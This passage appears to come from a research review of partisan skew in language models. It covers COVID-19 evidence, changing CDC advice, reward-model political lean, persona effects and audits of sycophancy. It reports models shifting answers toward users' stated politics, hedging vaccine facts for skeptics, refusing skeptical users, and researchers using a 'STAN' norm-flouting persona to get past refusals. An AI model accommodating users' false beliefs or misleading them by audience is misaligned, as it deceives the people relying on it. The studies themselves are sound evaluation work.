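No mask trial has found anything close to this, so the claim that a mask protects better than a vaccine counts as contradicted. The claim was more defensible in September 2020, before those results, when the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told senators that a mask was "more guaranteed" to protect him than a vaccine, which might not produce immunity in everyone.

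Protection against infection faded quickly, and new variants reduced it further. *Covid-19 Vaccine Effectiveness against the Omicron (B.1.1.529) Variant* (Andrews et al., 2022) estimated that two Pfizer doses were 65.5% effective against symptomatic Omicron infection after two to four weeks but only 8.8% after 25 weeks or more. Protection against severe illness lasted longer. Feikin and colleagues (2022) pooled studies from before Omicron and found that effectiveness against infection fell by 21 percentage points between the first and sixth months after vaccination, while effectiveness against severe disease fell by 10 points.

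Most people now have some immunity, so another dose adds less protection. Cai, Xie and Al-Aly (2025) studied nearly 300,000 U.S. veterans who got a flu shot in the fall of 2024, some of whom got a COVID-19 shot on the same day. Over six months, the COVID-19 vaccine was 39% effective against hospitalization and 64% effective against death, or about two fewer deaths per 10,000 people. Most of these veterans were older men, and the benefit for a healthy 25-year-old is probably much smaller.

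Vaccination also reduced transmission for a while. Eyre and colleagues (2022) traced the contacts of infected people in England. When the infected person had received two Pfizer doses, contacts were about half as likely to test positive for the Delta variant, although this effect shrank over the next three months.

The evidence contradicts claims from both sides. In July 2021, Joe Biden said, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations", which was false even then. It is also false that the vaccines never did anything to stop the spread.

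The best-established serious side effect of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Oster and colleagues (2022) found the highest rate among boys aged 16 and 17, with about 106 reported cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine. For the 2023–24 vaccines, U.S. labels give a rate of about 27 cases per million doses in males aged 12 to 24. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused blood clots, some of them fatal, in roughly four cases per million doses, and regulators restricted it in 2022.

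The evidence supports the claim that COVID-19 vaccines can inflame the heart. For older people, it contradicts the claim that the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease. For a healthy young man who has already been infected, that second claim is closer to unsettled, because both risks are very small and hard to compare.

### Effective does not mean compulsory

Even good evidence that a measure works doesn't settle whether a government should require it. Suppose universal masking would cut infections by a third, and a mandate raises mask-wearing from 60% to 80%. If the benefit again grows in proportion to wearing, the mandate reduces infections by about 8%:

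$$1-\frac{1-0.8/3}{1-0.6/3}\approx 0.08$$

Better studies could correct any number in this calculation. They could not show whether 8% fewer infections would justify fining people who refuse.

Arguments for a political position can still depend on facts. People often defend workplace vaccine mandates on the grounds that they protect colleagues, which depends on how much vaccination reduces transmission. This defense was stronger in the spring of 2021 than a year later, when Omicron was infecting many vaccinated people. A checker should rate an old argument against both the evidence available when it was made and current evidence.

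A sentence such as "the science supports a vaccine mandate" presents a policy preference as a research finding, which can reasonably be called skew even if the rest of the text is accurate. But it is not reasonable to call a model partisan for writing that vaccination lowers an older person's risk of dying from COVID-19, just because more Democrats than Republicans believe it. Adding a poorly supported counterclaim for balance would make the text less accurate.

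Partisan skew in factual claims should appear as uneven errors or uneven standards. A model might make more false claims that favor one party than the other. It might also add "some experts believe" to one side's claims but not to the other side's equally well-supported claims.

### When official advice changes

For years a checker could look up much of the medical consensus on vaccines in the CDC's recommendations. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), reviewed the evidence and voted, and the CDC's director decided whether to adopt the result. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members and appointed new ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026). Advice on COVID-19 vaccines then changed several times:

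| Period | Adults | Healthy children |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 27, 2025 | Recommended for all | Recommended for all |
| From May 27, 2025 | Recommended for all | Individual decision with a clinician |
| After the CDC adopted ACIP's September 2025 vote | Individual decision | Individual decision |
| After a court order of March 16, 2026 | Unclear for the coming season | Disputed |
| From September 23, 2026 | Recommended for all | Individual decision with a clinician |

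The court order suspended the new members' appointments and all committee votes after June 11, 2025. The advice was still unclear. In ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo*, a former CDC official argues that the shots might count as recommended because they were on the schedule, or might not because the earlier recommendation was for the previous season's vaccine. According to NCPA's *Guidelines on COVID-19 vaccines for this respiratory season* (2026), the CDC resolved this in September by keeping the July 2025 schedule in effect, citing legal uncertainties. The dispute over the appointments continued. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government argued to an appeals court on October 6 that the order was preventing the committee from meeting.

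Even careful organizations described the court order differently. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) includes the May 2025 directive on COVID-19 vaccines among the decisions the court overturned, so a reader could conclude that the CDC once again recommended the vaccine for every healthy child. But the CDC's *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccination Guidance for People Who Are Not Immunocompromised* (2026) still leaves most children's vaccination to parents and clinicians. It calls the vaccine "recommended through shared clinical decision making", which makes fact-checking harder. The claim "The CDC recommends the vaccine for children" is misleading without that qualification, but not plainly false.

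Medical bodies don't always agree with the agency. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, since children that young have a relatively high risk of severe illness. Checking a generated claim such as "doctors recommend the vaccine for healthy one-year-olds" requires asking separately whether the named body gave that advice on the relevant date and whether studies support the medical claim behind it. This example fails the first check because "doctors" is too vague.

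Two official bodies can accept the same studies but differ on how large a benefit has to be before they recommend a vaccine to everyone, which is partly a value judgment. Their disagreement therefore doesn't make the evidence unsettled. A checker should compare the evidence each body cites and how it reached its decision, and should not automatically side with either the government or the professional association. Dated copies of the advice help because agencies edit their pages. CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* describes a word-for-word comparison of the September 2026 guidance with the May 2025 version.

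No published test seems to cover how language models handled these changes. Such a test would need dated questions, because an outdated answer can be right by accident. A model that learned in early 2025 that the CDC recommends the vaccine for all adults would have been wrong that winter and right again the next September, without any new information. Asking about both adults and children, with and without web search, would help distinguish up-to-date answers from accidentally correct ones.

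### Does training for truth move a model left?

If accurate text about COVID-19 sometimes sounds Democratic, training a model to be truthful may also give it a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using reward models, which score text. Developers usually train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

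Three existing reward models of this kind all gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. The preferences they had learned from might explain that, so the researchers trained new reward models on facts instead:

1. They assembled four sets of true and false statements. One drew on Wikipedia, another on science questions and a third on questions designed to elicit false answers. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, which had 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods. MIT News' *Study* gives examples: a true statement puts the British Museum in London, and a false one makes the Danube the longest river in Africa.
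2. They searched the sets for political content, which made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and removed what they found.
3. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models, on each set. This made 12 combinations, each of which they ran five times on different divisions of the data.
4. They had the trained models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and written by GPT-3.5.

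Left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean usually grew with the size of the model.

The lean varied considerably by topic. The table adds the overall coefficient from Fulay and colleagues' regression to the coefficient for each topic. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

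| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Health care | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The models trained on facts had almost no lean on health care, the topic closest to vaccines. Their lean on climate change was close to the overall coefficient of −0.05, so the strong result on that topic comes mainly from the models trained on human preferences. If factual knowledge were causing the lean, one would expect it to be strongest on scientific subjects, but it was strongest on labor unions. The listed topics did not include vaccines or masks, so the study is only indirect evidence about either.

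Fulay and colleagues also tested whether writing style caused the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" unusually often, a model could learn to give text containing the word lower scores and so appear left-leaning. They trained a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the generated facts, so style may explain the result for that set. On the other three sets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the larger models. Simple differences in wording therefore probably don't explain most of the lean, but a three-word window can't detect subtler ones, such as how confident a whole sentence sounds.

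One pair of examples from MIT News suggests another possible cause. The left-leaning statement is that the government "should heavily subsidize health care", while the right-leaning one is that private markets "are still the best way" to make it affordable. Evidence could contradict only the claim about markets. A model trained to penalize doubtful assertions might score that claim lower without favoring either policy. In another pair, about paid family leave, both statements are about what should happen, so this problem doesn't affect every pair. Researchers could measure the effect by applying the splitting method above to the whole dataset and comparing only pairs in which both statements express a preference.

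There doesn't appear to be a direct replication or rebuttal, but later work bears on parts of the result. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voting guide, and also found a stronger left lean in larger models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces reward models' value biases to their base models. All 12 of Fulay and colleagues' combinations started from Pythia, so the lean may have come from Pythia's pretraining text and not from the facts. Training on the same facts with the true and false labels swapped would help to distinguish these explanations, because the lean should reverse if learning to prefer truth causes it.

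*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals of assistant training, such as avoiding harm, overlap with left-leaning values. That overlap could explain a lean in models trained on human preferences, but it is a weaker explanation for a lean in models trained on text about apolitical subjects such as rivers and museums.

### How accurate models are, and whether personas change that

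When models try to persuade people on political subjects in general, most of their claims are accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) rated 81% of these claims as accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100. But techniques that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One form of extra training raised persuasiveness by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Someone who asks for the most convincing case for or against a vaccine mandate may therefore get more false claims than someone who asks for a summary.

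There is less direct evidence on vaccines. Dhanuka and colleagues compared models' rebuttals of 40 anti-vaccine tweets with rebuttals by two people of average expertise, and judged that in many cases even small models were more factually accurate than the people. Because the comparison used only two people, neither of them an expert, it is not a demanding test of the models' accuracy.

Models are less reliable when judging other people's claims. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) tested 20 models on detecting misinformation in Portuguese-language messages that experts had already labeled. The experts had labeled two highly emotional, politicized messages as not misinformation, but 18 models misclassified one and 17 misclassified the other. Models also had trouble telling skepticism from false claims and often missed messages that created distrust through insinuation or selective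 facts. These were among the hardest examples, so they don't represent the models' overall accuracy. But they show a risk in using one model to fact-check another's partisan text, because the checking model could mistake angry rhetoric about freedom for a factual error.

A partisan persona can lower a model's accuracy. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash and colleagues (2025) gave eight models personas and asked them to tell true headlines from false ones. Personas reduced their performance by up to 9%. On a task about gun control, models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret scientific evidence correctly when it supported their assigned side. Neither result is specific to COVID-19, but together they make it more plausible that the doubts about masks in GPT-3's conservative voice came partly from the persona itself,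 and not only from the stance it was defending.

A model might repeat a false claim because its role calls for it, while still representing the claim internally as false. To investigate this, *Persona Perspectives* (2026) trains a classifier on a model's internal activity as it reads uncontroversial true and false statements with no persona. The paper then applies the classifier to 360 controversial statements, including some about COVID-19, while the model has a liberal or conservative persona. It concludes that adopting a viewpoint reorganizes the model's representations. Because the classifier reads activity from before the model answers, it can't show how many false claims about vaccines would appear in the finished text.

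## Changing who appears to be asking

A persona tells a model whom to speak as. A chatbot user can instead reveal something about themselves, such as voting Republican or distrusting vaccines, and then ask an ordinary question. If the answer shifts toward the user's side, most researchers call this sycophancy. The term implies a fault, and the shift is one when the user has a fact wrong, such as believing that masks deprive the wearer of oxygen. But evidence alone can't settle whether masks should be mandatory, so the worry there is that two people with opposite views may each come away thinking that an impartial source agrees with them.

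### Why training on ratings can make a model agree

If raters slightly favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model that guides the assistant's training learns to score agreement higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes the assistant more agreeable. In an idealized version of the training, the assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

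$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this training, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, agreeing answers then get a score advantage of $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx 0.2$. If every agreeing answer has the same score, and so does every other answer, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$:

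| Share of agreeing answers before training | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |

With enough pressure, a 55% preference among raters becomes an 88% rate of agreement in the assistant. The second row shows why training may change a model's factual answers less than its opinions. If a model almost never wrote that vaccines are dangerous before this training, the training has few such answers to promote. In real training the scores vary, and a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise the rate of agreement even if corrections score better on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that a scoring advantage for agreement was common and predicted which way the model's behavior drifted.

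In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of ratings to test whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. They used a language model to score how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims.

| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
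| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. That is fair to the raters, but training can still turn a weak preference into a strong tendency. The researchers also acknowledge that a model rewarded for endorsing true claims may learn to endorse claims in general. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, probably the closest category to an argument about mandates, the net preference for the more agreeable answer was 15 points in HH-RLHF,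 20 in Chatbot Arena and 3 in Community Alignment.

Human ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Developers also use models as raters, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on grades from another model. Inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher when the grading instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they downplayed them. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, were more sycophantic on subjective questions, including political ones that identified the user as liberal or conservative.

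Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A chatbot that stores such profiles could therefore accommodate users who have revealed nothing about themselves in the current conversation.

### One sentence about the user's party

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) ran the largest test with American party labels, reported in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three multiple-choice questionnaires: the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys. They then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most, adding a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view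 on the following question." In total, they collected 30,990 responses.

For the survey questions, the researchers measured how far the model's answer was, on average, from the answers of each party's supporters. In an invented example, a question has four answers, ordered from "very worried" to "not worried". Democrats choose them 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, and Republicans 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If the model picks "very worried", Democrats are on average 0.75 steps away and Republicans 2 steps away. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 3 steps, gives 0.25 and 0.67, so the model counts as closer to Democrats on that question.

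All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when the prompt didn't describe who was asking. The table gives the range across models for the 500 most partisan survey questions.

| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model, and moved every model to the Republican side on most questions. The progressive asker raised the share by 10 to 17 points. On the distance measure, the shift toward the conservative asker was about eight times the shift toward the progressive asker (0.081 versus 0.010).

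That ratio is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four rounds of answers instead of using one, the shift toward the progressive asker fell to 0.000, while the effect of the conservative asker barely changed. A safer conclusion is that the conservative asker had a large effect and the progressive asker a small one.

The difference may be mostly a ceiling effect. A model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has much more room to move right than left. By the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive asker moved the models from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the way to 100%, and the conservative asker moved them to 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to 0%. By this rough calculation, the two askers had about the same effect relative to the room available.

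*LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a study of Brazilian politics, also found that all 21 models it tested shifted toward the user's declared side, and most shifted further for right-wing users. The only model that did not start on the left, a version of Grok, was also one of the few that shifted further for left-wing users. Soares and colleagues add that the right-leaning statements they used may have been harder to endorse by default, which could exaggerate the models' apparent initial left lean.

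### Does the model guess who is testing it?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default lean is partly accommodation to the asker. On this view, a model given a bare survey question infers that the asker is a researcher who wants left-leaning answers, and supplies them. Telling the model that the asker is progressive adds little because it had already inferred something similar.

When asked which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" on the 30 most partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no asker described, 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

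The evidence for the second half of the theory is weaker. When the models rated the likely asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the center. Perhaps the models named the Democratic answer because they treated it as the correct one and assumed that people want correct answers.

If the lean came from answering as though a left-wing researcher were asking, describing a different asker should also remove much of it. Törnberg and Schimmel tried describing the asker as a student doing homework, an ordinary American and a retiree. The student description made no difference, and the other two moved the answers about 0.03 away from Democrats, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. Some of the default lean may come from tailoring answers to an imagined researcher, but these results suggest that most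 of it does not. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt.

Another possibility is that the models took "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this partly because the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models committed to their positions should resist moving. This argument isn't convincing, because if every model followed the instruction and ended up in about the same conservative place, those that started furthest left would also have moved furthest. With only six models, we can't tell from the correlation whether they were following an instruction or accommodating the user.

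### Three systems with the same average

A political view revealed in conversation is less likely to read as an instruction. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted 7,500 conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4. Some users greeted the system, raised a topic, expressed a view over four messages and said thanks. They then asked a test question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Other users went straight to the test question without revealing a view. Timoneda randomly assigned the users' views and ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and type of user.

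GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses. They first separated refusals, including bare lists of both sides, from answers. A balanced view counted as an answer if the system presented it as its own. The judges then scored the answers from 0 to 10.

Timoneda separates refusals from balanced answers because systems that treat their users very differently can have identical averages. In this invented example about abortion, 0 means that it should always be illegal and 10 that it should always be legal:

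| System | Liberal user | Undecided user | Conservative user | Average, counting refusals as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | 5 |
| Gives everyone the same balanced answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agrees with the user | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

An auditor who reported only the averages would call all three systems centrist, although the last one never gives a committed user a centrist answer. The systems differ in their refusal rates (100%, 0% and 0%) and in the gap between their answers to liberal and conservative users (undefined, 0 and 8 points). Users can't easily detect the difference because each sees only one conversation.

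The real systems varied nearly as much. On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, and its average ranged from 8.40 for the most liberal users to 4.82 for the most conservative. Gemma refused every time. Claude gave a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else, so the user's views affected whether it answered. DeepSeek refused 76% of the time, and its remaining answers ranged from 0.09 to 8.21 depending on the user. Those answers may not represent what it would have said in the conversations where it refused. Counting its refusals as 5 would shrink the measured accommodation by about three-quarters.

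On a climate change scale where 10 means that warming is human-caused and serious, four systems' answers to the most and least skeptical users differed by at most 0.2 points. Gemma refused to answer skeptics over 40% of the time. Grok averaged 6.78 for strong skeptics, compared with 9.64 in its first answers to users who had revealed nothing.

All six systems readily followed the user on a control question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda infers that they hold back on political topics because of a policy, not because they lack the ability to follow the user. That explanation fits abortion well, since a system that discusses pizza freely but refuses every question about abortion has almost certainly been trained to refuse. It fits climate change less well, since those answers may have stayed the same simply because the models had learned the facts thoroughly, as in the second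 row of the training example.

### Vaccine safety

Timoneda ran the same kind of test on vaccines and reports it in an appendix. Five users, ranging from strongly skeptical to strongly accepting, all asked whether vaccines are safe and effective. The strongly skeptical user said that vaccines do more harm than good and that drug companies bury the evidence. The moderately skeptical user thought that some vaccines matter but that the schedule keeps growing and the risks get played down. The third user was undecided. The moderately accepting user got the standard vaccines but disliked mandates, and the strongly accepting user considered the science settled.

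An unambiguous yes, which is the medical consensus, scores 10. An answer that treats the consensus and vaccine skepticism as equally credible scores 5, and one that rejects vaccines outright scores 0. Mentioning rare side effects does not lower the score. There were fifty conversations for each type of user, with three answers in each, for a total of 5,400 answers.

| System | Average first answer, no views revealed | Change per step toward accepting vaccines | Refused |
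|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.80 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.44 | 0.00 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.62 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 10.00 | 0.61 | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.98 | 0.70 | 0% |

Most systems stayed near the consensus whoever was asking. GPT-5.5 and Mistral hardly changed, and DeepSeek's score fell noticeably only for moderately skeptical users, to 8.67. Claude averaged at least 9.87 for every user who had expressed a view. Its lower score of 8.44 is not directly comparable because it covers only first answers. The higher averages also include the two answers Claude gave after the user pressed for directness, and that pressure may have removed some hedging.

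Gemma refused 47% of the time when the user was strongly skeptical and no more than 5% of the time otherwise. Its answers averaged 8.0 for strong skeptics and 8.2 for moderate ones, compared with 9.9 or more for everyone else. So the users most likely to hold false beliefs about vaccines were the least likely to get a clear correction. An audit that excluded refusals would miss much of this difference.

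Grok never refused, but its answers moved much further from the consensus. It averaged 5.21 for strongly skeptical users and 3.71 for moderately skeptical ones. On the scoring scale, an answer of 3 or 4 is substantially skeptical, for example because it calls the vaccine schedule too aggressive. (These averages pool all three answers, so they also aren't strictly comparable with the 6.98 in the table.)

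The strongly skeptical user got the more accurate answers from Grok. Grok may be more likely to correct a sweeping claim, such as that vaccines do more harm than good, than a complaint about drug companies' profits, which is easier to agree with. If so, a test that uses only extreme users would underestimate accommodation.

Accommodation does not account for all of Grok's distance from the consensus. Timoneda codes the five types of user from −2 to +2, with 150 answers each, so the published slope can be used to work backward to the users who accepted vaccines:

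$$0.70=\frac{-2(5.21)-3.71+a+2b}{10}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{a+2b}{3}\approx 7.0$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are Grok's averages for moderately and strongly accepting users. Their weighted average is about 7, compared with the consensus score of 10. Grok therefore hedged even with people who already thought vaccines were safe, and it hedged more with skeptics.

These results are limited as evidence about COVID-19. GPT-5.5, one of the systems under test, was the only judge on vaccines, though this may not matter much because its scores on climate change correlated at 0.96 with Claude's. A larger problem is that the scripts mention measles and childhood shots but never COVID-19, and the parties differ far more over COVID-19 vaccines than over others. The question was also about safety, not mandates. A question about requiring COVID-19 vaccination might produce results closer to those on abortion,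 with frequent refusals and larger shifts.

The results may also be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, and Timoneda shows how much answers can change between releases. On abortion, Grok 3 averaged 9.24 for strongly liberal users in February 2026, and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.41 for the same users in July. Both versions leaned toward restrictions when they answered conservatives. With refusals counted as 5, the overall average changed only slightly, from 5.10 to 4.72.

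Accommodation may also spread between topics. After the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns, which had not come up before. Grok answered just "yes" 35% of the time to strongly anti-abortion users and never to users who supported abortion rights. The effect was not statistically significant when Claude alone scored the answers, because Claude gave a bare "yes" and a bare "no" the same score. The system had also just been made to guess the user's politics, which may have made them more salient than usual. But if the finding holds, a user who complains about gun laws could get a different answer about mask mandates without expressing a view on mandates.

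### Stated identity and stated opinion

Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment gave the models party labels but no opinion to agree with, while Timoneda's users expressed opinions without naming a party. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues separated identity from opinion.

They wrote 450 short news items about policy disputes, each with evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment on them. Some prompts included only the news item. Others added a description of the user as one of nine political types defined by Pew, a first-person opinion with no clues to the writer's identity, or both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The table shows the gap between the effects of right-leaning and left-leaning information for four of the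 models.

| Model | Gap from identity alone | Gap from opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 14.4 | Among the smallest |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Models that shifted most when given the user's political type tended to shift least when the user expressed an opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across all 13 models. Kimi shifted enormously when given the user's political type but moved away from the user's opinion, so a test that only had users express opinions would rate it as resistant to accommodation.

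Giving a model both kinds of information had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, since the second kind added little to the first. The average shift with both was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5.

The judges found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts when the prompt contained only the news item, compared with 20% when it included an identity and 28% when it included an opinion. A shift in position may therefore be harder to notice when it responds to an identity than when it responds to an opinion, because the text more often looks balanced.

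The prompt may account for some of the identity effect. It stated that the model was writing for a user with the background described, which is close to a request for a tailored answer. Language models also wrote the news items and opinions and scored the comments. Their scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) on a sample of 100 comments with both kinds of information. The five policy areas were the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, so the results may not apply to vaccines or masks.

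The error is most worrying when a user's identity and opinion conflict. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved nearly 7 points to the right. The three judges agreed less about comments on these combined prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the same error could easily occur with mask mandates, which just over half of Republicans in the YouGov poll supported. A model that inferred their views from their party would misjudge most Republicans, and might continue to do so even after they stated their opinions.

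## Changing the wording, the writing task and the topic

Even when users reveal nothing about themselves, a model's answer can depend on how they phrase the request, what kind of text they want and which issue they raise. An assistant model might pick "support" in a survey question about mask mandates but write a balanced essay on the same topic. Neither result alone would show that the model leans left.

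### What makes a skew systematic

Partisan skew is a systematic difference, so its direction should stay the same when a researcher rewords the prompt, asks for another kind of text, changes the topic or switches models. If a model's text favors mask mandates however the prompt is worded, and in essays as well as questionnaires, the model has a lean on that topic. The researcher would need similar results on other topics to call the model left-leaning in general, and from other models as well to attribute the lean to the way companies usually train them.

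Generating more text about the same issue doesn't make up for missing topics. Suppose a researcher scores each text from −1 (the Republican side) to 1 (the Democratic side) and averages the scores to estimate a model's general lean. The standard error of that average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{TW}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{TWR}}$$

$T$ is the number of topics, $W$ the number of wordings per topic and $R$ the number of texts per wording. The three $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations. They measure how much the lean varies between topics, between wordings of one topic and between texts from the same prompt. With invented values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, three ways of spending 2,000 texts give very different margins of error:

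| Topics | Wordings per topic | Texts per wording | Margin of error for the general lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | ±0.63 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | ±0.57 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | ±0.08 |

The second design would measure a model's lean on vaccines and masks very well but would reveal little about its lean on taxes or immigration. The problem is worse than the table shows, because the formula treats the topics as independent random choices, but vaccines and masks are closely related, and researchers choose them because the parties disagree about them.

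### Why a questionnaire may not predict an essay

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest way to cover many topics. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024), Peng, Yang and colleagues asked 43 models released in 2023 and 2024 survey questions on nine topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change. Most of the models leaned left or center-left. Neither a model's size nor its openness strongly predicted how it behaved.

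Models that give left-leaning survey answers may still write balanced essays. Suppose a model gives "support" a probability of 55% and "oppose" 45%. If the researcher records only the most likely answer, it will be "support" every time. In an essay, the same model has room to raise objections, so the result may be balanced. Conversely, a model trained to choose "neither" in surveys might write a one-sided blog post, because blog posts usually take a side.

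Peng and colleagues wanted to avoid personas, since most users don't ask a chatbot to play a role. But some models refused to answer sensitive questions, so the researchers added a second prompt that told the model to pretend to be "STAN", a character who strives to avoid norms and answers as directly as possible. This should produce more answers, but STAN is also a persona, and a character who flouts norms may express different political views from the assistant that users normally see.

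A questionnaire also looks like a test. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, models that guessed a researcher was asking usually gave the multiple-choice format as their reason. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models often took different stances in multiple-choice tests than in more realistic open-ended ones.

### Which introductions move the answers

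The way a prompt introduces a political leaning also affects a model's answers. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) expanded a 20-question test from 1996 into 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. They introduced a left-wing or right-wing leaning in several ways and counted how many answers differed between the left-wing and right-wing versions.

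| How the prompt introduced the leaning | Effect on most models |
|---|---|
| The word "left" or "right" in the system prompt | Small |
| Positions on nine topics in the system prompt | Small |
| Four sample questions with partisan answers in the user's message | Substantial, mainly on economic questions |
| One to nine such samples | Larger with more samples |

A system prompt contains instructions that apply to a whole conversation. Three small models, Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, were exceptions because their answers changed markedly in every version. Mistral 7B's answers also changed with the system prompt, but mostly on personal freedom.

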